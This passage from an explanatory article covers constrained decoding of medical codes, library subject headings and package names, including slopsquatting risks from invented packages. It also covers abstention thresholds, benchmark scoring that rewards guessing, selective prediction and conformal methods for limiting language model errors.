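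A second way is to let the model describe the answer in its own words and have a program find the nearest entry, usually by comparing vectors as in retrieval. A model that can't remember E11.65 may still write "type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar", which is close to the code's official description. But there is always a nearest entry, even if it is a poor match, so the program needs a minimum similarity below which it returns nothing. Entries with similar wording can also differ in an important way, such as left eye versus right eye.

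The third way, constrained decoding, blocks any continuation that would take the answer outside the list as the model writes it. The developer needs either access to the model's probabilities at each step or a provider that offers the feature. Providers limit the length of the list. Xu and Bouyarmane cite a maximum of 1,000 values for OpenAI and report that Google's Gemini fails at about 120, so neither could take all of ICD-10-CM. Their own software prepares a list of 100,000 values in 67 milliseconds.

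### Decoding on a list of four codes

Constrained decoding usually stores the list of allowed answers as a prefix tree, or trie, in which entries that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) used a trie to restrict a model's output to the names of entities in a database.

This example uses a list of four codes: E10.9 (type 1 diabetes without complications), E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications), E11.65 (type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar) and I10 (high blood pressure). The table shows how a model codes the diabetic patient who takes metformin. The probabilities are invented, and each character counts as one token.

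| Written so far | Allowed next | Model's own probabilities | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | E, I | E 0.90, I 0.02, others 0.08 | E 0.98, I 0.02 |
| E | 1 | 1 0.95, others 0.05 | 1 1.00 |
| E1 | 0, 1 | 1 0.80, 0 0.15, others 0.05 | 1 0.84, 0 0.16 |
| E11 | . | . 0.99, others 0.01 | . 1.00 |
| E11. | 6, 9 | 9 0.60, 6 0.10, others 0.30 | 9 0.86, 6 0.14 |
| E11.9 | end | 9 0.70, end 0.30 | end 1.00 |

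At each step, the program makes every blocked token impossible by setting its log-probability to minus infinity, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. In the last row, the model would probably have added another 9 and produced E11.99, the nonexistent code from the hospital example, but the tree allows it only to stop. The model would write exactly E11.9 about 12% of the time without blocking and about 71% with it.

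Real tokens often cover several characters, such as "E11", so the software must also work out which tokens stay inside the tree at each point. Xu and Bouyarmane do this before the model starts writing. On a list of 1,000 values, finding the allowed tokens then takes 0.65 microseconds per step, compared with 5.8 microseconds for XGrammar, a widely used general-purpose tool.

The same tree can also hide an error that would otherwise be detectable. Suppose E11.9 is right for another patient, but the model favours E10.10, the code for type 1 diabetes with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. E10.10 is not among the four codes. After "E1", the model gives 0 a probability of 60% and 1 a probability of 40%. After "E10.", it gives 9 only 5%, because it favours E10.10, and after "E11.", it gives 9 a probability of 90%. In both cases, the remaining probability goes to digits that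 the list rules out. If the model samples from these probabilities, the three procedures below produce very different results.

| Procedure | E11.9 (right) | E10.9 (wrong) | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up once and reject | 36% | 3% | 61% |
| Retry until a code passes | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Block at each step | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Blocking does badly because it considers only the next token. The model chooses "E10." before blocking removes the continuation it rated most probable, which leaves E10.9. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of decoding myopic, and *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the resulting bias as one of the two main problems with prefix trees. The remedy is to compare the probabilities of whole codes. A program can compute all of them when there are only four codes,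 and for long lists it can use beam search, which keeps several partial answers, often around ten, and drops the least probable as it goes. In this example, a beam of two would keep both "E10." and "E11." and finally select E11.9.

### Codes from memory and codes from a search

Medical codes are a hard test of memory because most of their digits give no clue to their meaning. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave four models the descriptions of more than 27,000 codes from a year of care at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and asked for the codes. The models didn't have to interpret a patient's record, yet all of them got fewer than half right. GPT-4 did best, with exact-match rates that Kwan (2024), in *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools*, quotes as 45.9% for ICD-9-CM (the older US version),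 33.9% for ICD-10-CM and 49.8% for CPT, a list of medical procedures. Those models are obsolete, but the weakness persists in newer ones, which invented SNOMED codes in the study by Born and colleagues.

Kwan gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a search engine over the ICD-10-CM list. The search returned 15 candidates for each of 100 diagnoses, and the model chose one. It got all 100 right, compared with 6 without the search. Many of its answers without the search were close. For glaucoma caused by inflammation in the right eye, it gave the code for glaucoma caused by drugs in an unspecified eye. The published examples use the wording of the code list itself, so an ordinary text search might have done nearly as well. Doctors' notes rarely match the official descriptions so closely.

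de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, used less tidy inputs: 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, each needing a code from ICPC-2, a classification for primary care. A search engine retrieved candidates and 33 models chose among them. The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of right codes that the model found, and which reach 1 for perfect coding. Twenty-eight models scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.85. Improving the search could add up to 4 points (0.04), since a model can't choose the right code from the candidates if the search missed it.

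Mount Sinai later tested a lookup on whole notes from 500 emergency visits. Each of nine models described the diagnosis in words, and a search found ten similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, along with how often each diagnosis occurred. The model then chose one of the ten. The hospital's own announcement, *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*, reports accuracy equal to or better than that of human coders, but it covers only the primary diagnosis. AJMC (2025) reports that the hospital was piloting the method in its records system and planned to extend it to secondary diagnoses and procedures.

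*A Survey of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2023) warned that a model shown a list of candidate codes may still choose one outside the list or one that doesn't exist. Most of de Almeida and colleagues' models returned valid codes, though those with fewer than 3 billion parameters had trouble with the format. A developer can remove the remaining risk by building a small prefix tree from each set of candidates.

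A model can also be trained to produce the right codes instead of searching for them. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3-70B on synthetic clinical notes and raised its F1 score for exact ICD-10 codes from 0.180 to 0.704. The tuned model scored 0.864 on the broad category of the diagnosis. Many of its errors were therefore in details such as the type of complication, where the wrong code is still a valid ICD-10 code. The test notes were also synthetic, so the scores may be lower on real notes.

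### Subject headings for library books

D'Souza and colleagues organised a competition to assign subjects to German and English records from Germany's national library for science and technology. Fourteen teams submitted results from systems that used each record's title and abstract to suggest subjects from a list of 204,739 GND headings.

The DNB-AI team used the second way of enforcing a list. Several language models wrote free keywords, and an embedding model mapped each keyword to the nearest heading. Another model then rated the relevance of each heading from 0 to 10, and the system ranked the headings by combining this rating with how strongly the first models had supported each one. None of the models needed further training. The Annif team relied mainly on traditional text classifiers and used a language model to translate records and write extra training examples.

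Annif found the largest share of the headings that librarians had already assigned. Averaged over lists of 5 to 50 suggestions, it found 63% and DNB-AI found 56%. When librarians rated the suggestions for 122 records, DNB-AI scored highest. They judged 53% of its top five suggestions correct and another 21% technically correct but irrelevant. The other 26% were wrong, although all were genuine headings. Some wrong suggestions were unavoidable, because the scoring counts five headings even for a book that needs only three.

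The two rankings differ partly because several headings can suit one book, and the catalogue records only those a librarian chose. Overlapping headings also cause problems when a model must pick one. If it gives "Electric cars" and "Electric vehicles" 30% each and "Batteries" 40%, a program that takes the most probable heading will return "Batteries", although the other two mean nearly the same thing and total 60%. The vocabulary's links between related headings could help a program detect such cases and add the probabilities together.

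### Invented software packages

Programmers install shared code, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and upload malware under it, which then runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's suggestion. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

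*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the mentions were invented. Spracklen and colleagues used the same questions in a 2024 study and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The commercial rate has therefore barely changed, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had a lower rate than the earlier open models, at 4.8%. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

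The study also shows that the number of invented packages counted depends heavily on the list used. Earlier versions of the paper used package lists from 2025 and counted 1,394 invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5. The live check reduced this to 1,098. Of the mentions removed, 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists. Another 189 were correct import statements. For example, Python code imports "yaml", but the package is called PyYAML, so a checker that compares the two names will reject working code.

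A lookup can also accept an invented name if someone has since registered it. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models wrote them, someone had registered 25 about six months later, at least one with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Anyone can add a package to these registries, so an entry does not show that a package is safe. A company can instead check against its own list of approved packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a tool that monitors package names as the model writes them and prevents invented ones, but it does not protect against a malicious package already in the list.

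Medical lists need the same care with dates. ICD-10-CM has a new release each October, and a code that is valid today may not have been valid on the day of the visit. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) solves this for packages by recording release dates, so that a program can reconstruct the list for any day. Once a new code is added to the list, blocking will allow it, but if the code was not in the model's training data, the model is still likely to give it a low probability. Mapping and retrieval handle new codes better because they use the code's description.

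### When no entry fits

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking never lowers the probability of the right answer if the list contains it and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. At each step of the answer, the list allows some share of the probability, and blocking divides the answer's probability by the product of these shares, Z. Z is at most 1, so the answer's probability can't fall. In the ketoacidosis example, Z is 0.9 for E11.9, so its probability rises from 36% to 40%.

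This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the probability of the wrong code in that example rose from 3% to 60%. If the right answer isn't on the list, its probability drops to zero. A patient with ketoacidosis would get E10.9, the code for type 1 diabetes without complications. Someone reading the bill or the hospital's statistics would have no reason to question it, because it is an ordinary code.

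The obvious remedy is to add "none of these" to the list, with a version of it in every branch of the tree. If the model can choose it only at the start, it may write "E10." and then have no way to indicate that the right code is missing from that branch. ICD-10-CM already has many such options, such as "other specified injury of right renal vein". They preserve what is known and record that the more precise codes don't apply. A developer can also count how often the model chooses each one to find gaps in the list.

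Adding an option for cases where no entry is right doesn't ensure that a model will use it. Gemini's retrieval product was instructed to decline when its documents lacked the answer, but it almost never declined. A model could also overuse the option when the choice is difficult. The developer therefore needs test cases with no right entry as well as ordinary ones.

Blocking also hides the model's uncertainty. After "E10.", the tree leaves only the 9, so the program records a probability of 100% for a digit that the model gave 5%. Saving the original probabilities preserves this information. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of how constrained decoding affects whether models decline to use a tool, measures how much probability the blocking removes and calls it "masked mass". A high value can mean that the model's preferred answer isn't on the list, or only that the model was about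 to write "The code is" first. It is therefore a reason to check the case, but it doesn't prove that no entry fits.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Developers use the same blocking technique to make models answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that such formats make models reason worse. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in ordinary text and 49% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 49%, and Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%. The researchers' program could not read 60% of Haiku's JSON answers, which probably explains much of its drop.

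These figures come from instructions in the prompt, not from blocking. With JSON mode, which does constrain the output, GPT-3.5 Turbo did especially badly at joining the last letters of several words. It put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, which are closer to choosing from a controlled vocabulary, JSON mode often matched ordinary text and sometimes beat it. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was markedly better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases with JSON mode.

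In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, which sells structured-output software. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an independent developer's retest, also attributes the Llama results mostly to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of another model to extract the answers. The retest still found that structured outputs can hurt performance.

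Lee and colleagues measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately. Six open models averaged 61.5% on mathematics, science and logic questions in free text, 57.3% when prompted to use a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gained one to three points on average from the request. However, GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score dropped by 59 points when the software forced it to use XML, another structured format, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem.

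Nguyen and colleagues found that blocking helped when they held the prompt, the format and, where possible, the reasoning fixed. For the last-letter task they allowed only answers with the right number of letters, and Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.9%. This result is compatible with the drop that Tam and colleagues saw, because their comparison used different prompts and formats, but it suggests that blocking itself was not the main cause of that drop. The benefit depends on knowing something true about the answer in advance, such as its length.

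Both camps advise letting the model reason freely and restricting only the final answer. When Lee and colleagues had open models answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. *CRANE* (2025) does this in one pass by turning the restriction on when the model writes an opening marker before the answer and off when it writes a closing marker.

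Xu and Bouyarmane's results for choosing labels are more mixed. In classifying questions by type, Qwen3-8B got 42% right with a prefix tree alone and 63% when it reasoned first, but reasoning first lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 73% to 60%. In classifying requests to a digital assistant, the tree alone lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72% to 63%. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem seems to rule out such a loss, so free answers were probably scored more leniently, for instance by accepting a label with extra words around it.

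Small models need the most caution. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a rigid format can use up a significant part of a model's capacity if it has fewer than 3 billion parameters, and that the worrying result is a "wrong answer, valid schema". According to *Repair, Not Improvement*, the paper recommends reporting separately how many outputs are valid, how many are correct, and how many are valid but wrong. The last figure matters most for a hospital that assigns codes automatically, because no lookup will catch those errors.

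## When a model should decline to answer

If no code on a list fits a patient, or a model can't tell which one does, the best output may be no code. Abstaining prevents an error but gives up the chance of a right answer. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The correctness threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

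p − (1 − p) × L

The average score for answering is higher than the 0 points for abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold. The last column of the table shows the average score for an answer that is 85% likely to be right.

| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only if p is above | Average score at p = 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.85 |
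| 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.40 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.50 |
| 99 | 99% | −14.00 |

The same answer is therefore worth giving when the penalty for an error is three times the reward for a right answer, but not when it is nine times the reward.

Adding the error penalty L to every score and dividing by 1 + L doesn't change which choice is best. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention L/(1 + L), which is also the confidence threshold for answering. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version of the scoring in their prompts because it is easier to understand. They trace the idea of penalising errors to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition.

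For any other set of scores, the threshold is (abstain − wrong)/(right − wrong). The KnowRL reward from Ren and colleagues gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, an answer earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, which beats the refusal's 1 point only when p is above two thirds. A model that rarely knows the answer should therefore refuse nearly every question, as the published KnowRL model did when Amatya and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so its threshold is 50%. Lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.5 would move the threshold to 25%, and raising it to +0.5 would move it to 75%.

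### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. This is the case where L = 0, so the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. Even a random guess at a birthday might earn a point, which "I don't know" never does. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever a model believes about a question, because at least one plausible answer must have some chance of being right, and giving it earns more on average than abstaining.

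In OpenAI's announcement of their work, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

For the *Nature* paper, they ran the two models again, both with the plain questions and with an instruction never to abstain.

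| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini, the cautious one, was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the plain questions came from abstaining, not from knowing less. It also chose well when to abstain, because roughly nine in ten of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Forcing it to answer added about 6 percentage points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones. Even so, if a wrong answer loses 1 point, GPT-5-mini averages −0.05 points per question when free to abstain, slightly worse than if it abstained on everything.

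Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its graders score responses to real user requests out of 10. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by admitting uncertainty.

They argue that these scores help keep models guessing, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. Developers do have this incentive, but the paper doesn't measure how strongly they respond to it. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini, despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, suggests that they don't always do so. The evidence is more direct for training. TruthRL's two-way reward gives no credit for abstaining, and a model trained with it stopped abstaining altogether.

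### The *Nature* experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the choice of score would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces errors. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

The table shows the results with and without this rule. In the columns for right and wrong answers, the prompt did not mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. In the last two columns, the prompt stated a threshold of 50%, which corresponds to L = 1.

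| Model | Right, alone | Right, with rule | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with rule | Score at L = 1, alone | Score at L = 1, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The rule lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its right answers by 7. The rule raised every model's score when the penalty was stated.

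Most of the benefit comes from having a penalty, although the paper presents this as an argument for stating the penalty in the prompt. When the researchers applied the same penalty without stating it, the rule still raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty without using the rule raised GPT-5's score only to 0.18. The paper also reports that the rule helps when errors carry no penalty, but the researchers tested that with a different version, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

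Comparing two answers worked better here than it did for the much smaller tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested, though their test covered only very confident answers. The rule still misses errors that a model repeats. About a quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave under the rule were wrong, so unless the model abstained more often, it would only break even at L = 3.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the rule, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and followed the rule would not score below zero on average, because it would answer only when it could expect to gain points.

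### Newer results that count errors separately

In *SimpleQA*-style tests, accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the remaining questions a model got wrong rather than declined. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that reports both right and wrong answers, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, but the prompt doesn't state a penalty for wrong answers. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1.

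Only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not get right. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an abstention. GPT-5's rate was 81%, but it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. A model that got 90% of the questions right and the other 10% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

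Errors can fall without any gain in accuracy, as they did between two later models. On an earlier version of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of the questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55%. Based on their scores of 16 and 33, wrong answers fell from about 40% of questions to about 22%.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the older ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. The same answers would score 43 if each error deducted 3 points instead of 1, and −29 if each deducted 9.

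Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answered fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly. Even with a penalty of 9 per error, it would score above zero if it got roughly 30% of the questions right. The best model therefore depends on the penalty, although Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated a high one. A low hallucination rate alone is not impressive, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate at 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

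### Do models act on a stated penalty?

A prompt that mentions abstaining might make a model abstain more even if the model ignores the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these two effects in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

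One possible reason is that the models couldn't estimate their chances of being right. To test this, Moon showed the models an answer, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly at it. A model that responded gradually would also score well below 1, but 0.04 is close to no response.

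These are small models, and the four in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold, but size may not be the whole explanation. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompts stated a penalty of between 1 and 100 points and asked the models to maximise their expected score. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalty, where they should have answered only if they were about 99% sure. The difference may come from the questions, since a model may be less likely to abstain when it has worked through a problem than when it can't recall a date.

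### Choosing which answers to show

A developer can instead let the model answer every question and have a separate program decide which answers to show. The program withholds any answer whose confidence score falls below a set minimum. Researchers call this selective prediction, or selective answering, and measure it by coverage, the share of questions for which an answer is shown, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system shows answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and 60 of them are wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 10%. Raising the minimum lowers coverage, and it also lowers the risk if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence scores than correct ones.

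A system can easily achieve low risk by abstaining on nearly everything, so a good evaluation also checks the answers the system withheld. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for a best guess after every abstention. Their method, also called I-CALM, asks for a confidence score, states rewards for answering and abstaining, and adds principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last two columns cover all the model's answers, including the guesses.

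| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 47% |
| Minimum confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 64% | 81% |

Telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" gave the lowest risk but withheld more than half of its right answers. The same instruction made Llama-3-8B answer only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM did slightly worse than simply setting a minimum confidence for GPT-5 mini, but better for the other two models. I-CALM also didn't get GPT-5 mini to follow the stated rewards. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, so the model should have answered only when it was more than 70% likely to be right. Only 64.5% of its answers were right, so it would have scored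 higher by always abstaining.

Better confidence scores can improve both coverage and risk. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and graded them. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether an answer was right from the question and answer alone. As a baseline, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and adjusted its probabilities using 500 other questions.

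On new trivia questions, with thresholds of 65% and 85%, the trained selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Moving the threshold alone could not have done both, so the selector must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training the model itself to abstain gave no consistent gain in the same study. The selector's benefits carried over poorly to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, where it beat the baseline but scored below always abstaining.

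### Conformal guarantees

In these experiments, the error rate is whatever turns up in testing. Conformal methods choose the minimum confidence so that the error rate stays below a limit, α, that the developer sets in advance. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, do this in three steps:

1. They collect n questions with known answers, and have the model answer each one several times.
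2. They score each chosen answer by how many of the other samples agree with it.
3. They pick the lowest minimum score for which (wrong answers shown + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may show up to 49 wrong answers. Counting the next question as an error too brings the maximum to 50 out of 1,000. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so the chance of a wrong answer to it is at most 5%. This holds for any model and any confidence score, however bad.

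The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, not just the questions answered, so a system that answers only 10% of questions could meet a 5% limit with half of its answers wrong. A system that never answers always meets it. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample on 8% of questions, agreement between samples can't separate those errors from right answers it repeats just as consistently. A system that relies on agreement must then abstain on every question to stay below 5%. This is a serious problem for tuned models, which often repeat their confident errors across samples.

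The limit also applies to the average error rate across all questions, so some kinds of question, such as those about rare diseases, can have a much higher error rate if the rest have a lower one. The limit is averaged over possible sets of labelled examples too, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. A developer who wants the limit to hold for 95% of such sets needs a wider margin. With the simplest formula for this margin, the 999 examples would allow only 11 wrong answers instead of 49.

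Most importantly, the new questions must resemble the labelled ones. Formally, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A hospital that sets its threshold on cardiology notes and then uses the system in paediatrics breaks this assumption, and the limit may no longer hold. Newer methods, including the one in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), still depend on exchangeability.

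Results with ordinary thresholds, which come with no guarantee, suggest that such changes matter in practice. Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on trivia, and it did poorly on NQ-Open. Moon set a threshold on one set of questions and applied it to another, where it did worse than offering the models "I abstain" as a reply. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that changing how the model runs after calibration also breaks the assumption, even if the questions stay the same. A developer therefore needs to label new examples and set the threshold again whenever the questions or the system change.

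### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that even a model that can abstain whenever it is unsure must sometimes make an error. They start with any list of models that a program could generate, which can include every current model. They number the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define a truth in which the right answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

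A small change to the argument makes each model wrong infinitely often. The right answer to each question now differs from the answer given by every model up to that number. For question 5, for example, it is an answer that none of models 0 to 5 gives. Model 3 is therefore wrong on question 3 and every question after it. More training data or a different network design doesn't help, because the improved model is also on the list.

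The proof is sound, but its definition of hallucination is very broad. Each question has exactly one right answer, and anything else counts as hallucination, including "I don't know". Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They reply that a useful model must eventually answer a question that was not in its training data, and that its answer will be wrong under some possible truth. This shows that no model can be right under every possible truth, without showing that any model must be wrong about the actual world. They also say that the theorem doesn't cover models that can consult an outside source such as a database.

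Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the inevitability theorem but dispute its practical importance. A model that made errors only on questions longer than a novel, for instance, would fail on infinitely many questions, but users would hardly ever see an error. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes. Their proof does not assume that the truth has patterns a model could learn, so the amount of data it needs may be far beyond any real collection. The result therefore does not predict how often real models will make errors.

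Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are avoidable because models can abstain. Their pretraining theorems constrain only calibrated models, so they don't rule this out. In a talk on this work, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. OpenAI adds in its announcement that recognising one's limits can be easier than being accurate. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

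The two positions are compatible. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid errors by answering fewer questions. Neither side proves how many questions a model could answer while making almost no errors, which is what matters to users. The experiments above suggest that current models still have to withhold many right answers to make so few errors.

### What an abstention costs

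The threshold is only useful if someone sets L, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely do. The right value also varies widely. They note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any L above zero fits that ranking, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. In practice, whoever builds the system for a particular task has to choose L. Some models respond poorly to a stated threshold, so that person should measure how it affects errors and right answers instead of relying on the prompt.

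The calculation so far also assumes that abstaining does no harm. But a nurse who gets no answer has to look it up, and a user with nobody else to ask may turn to a worse source. If an abstention loses A points, the threshold for answering falls to (L − A)/(1 + L). With L = 9, an abstention that loses 2 points lowers the threshold from 90% to 70%. If an abstention loses as many points as an error, the model should always answer. A system that refuses most questions may therefore do more harm than its low error rate suggests, and people may stop using it.

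Instead of declining outright, a model can say that it would guess E11.9 but isn't sure, which gives a human coder somewhere to start. It can also search for the answer or pass the question to a person. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but few errors suit systems of this kind. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right but gave a wrong answer to just 26% of the rest. When a search is quick and usually succeeds, abstaining does little harm, so the developer can set a high threshold for answering.

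## How reliable an output must be for a given task

In the example of the 50-claim patient summary, checking and correcting left 0.8% of the claims unsupported. A hospital can't decide from that figure alone whether to use such summaries, because the figure doesn't show which claims are wrong or how much harm they could do. A reliability requirement states in advance which errors a task can tolerate. It has five parts:

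1. The unit counted, such as a claim, a document or a patient.
2. The errors that matter. A hospital might count a missing allergy but ignore a wrong room number.
3. The highest tolerable rate of those errors.
4. The evidence that the system meets the rate, including how many cases someone checked and how.
5. What happens to an output that fails. A program might delete it, or a person might correct it.

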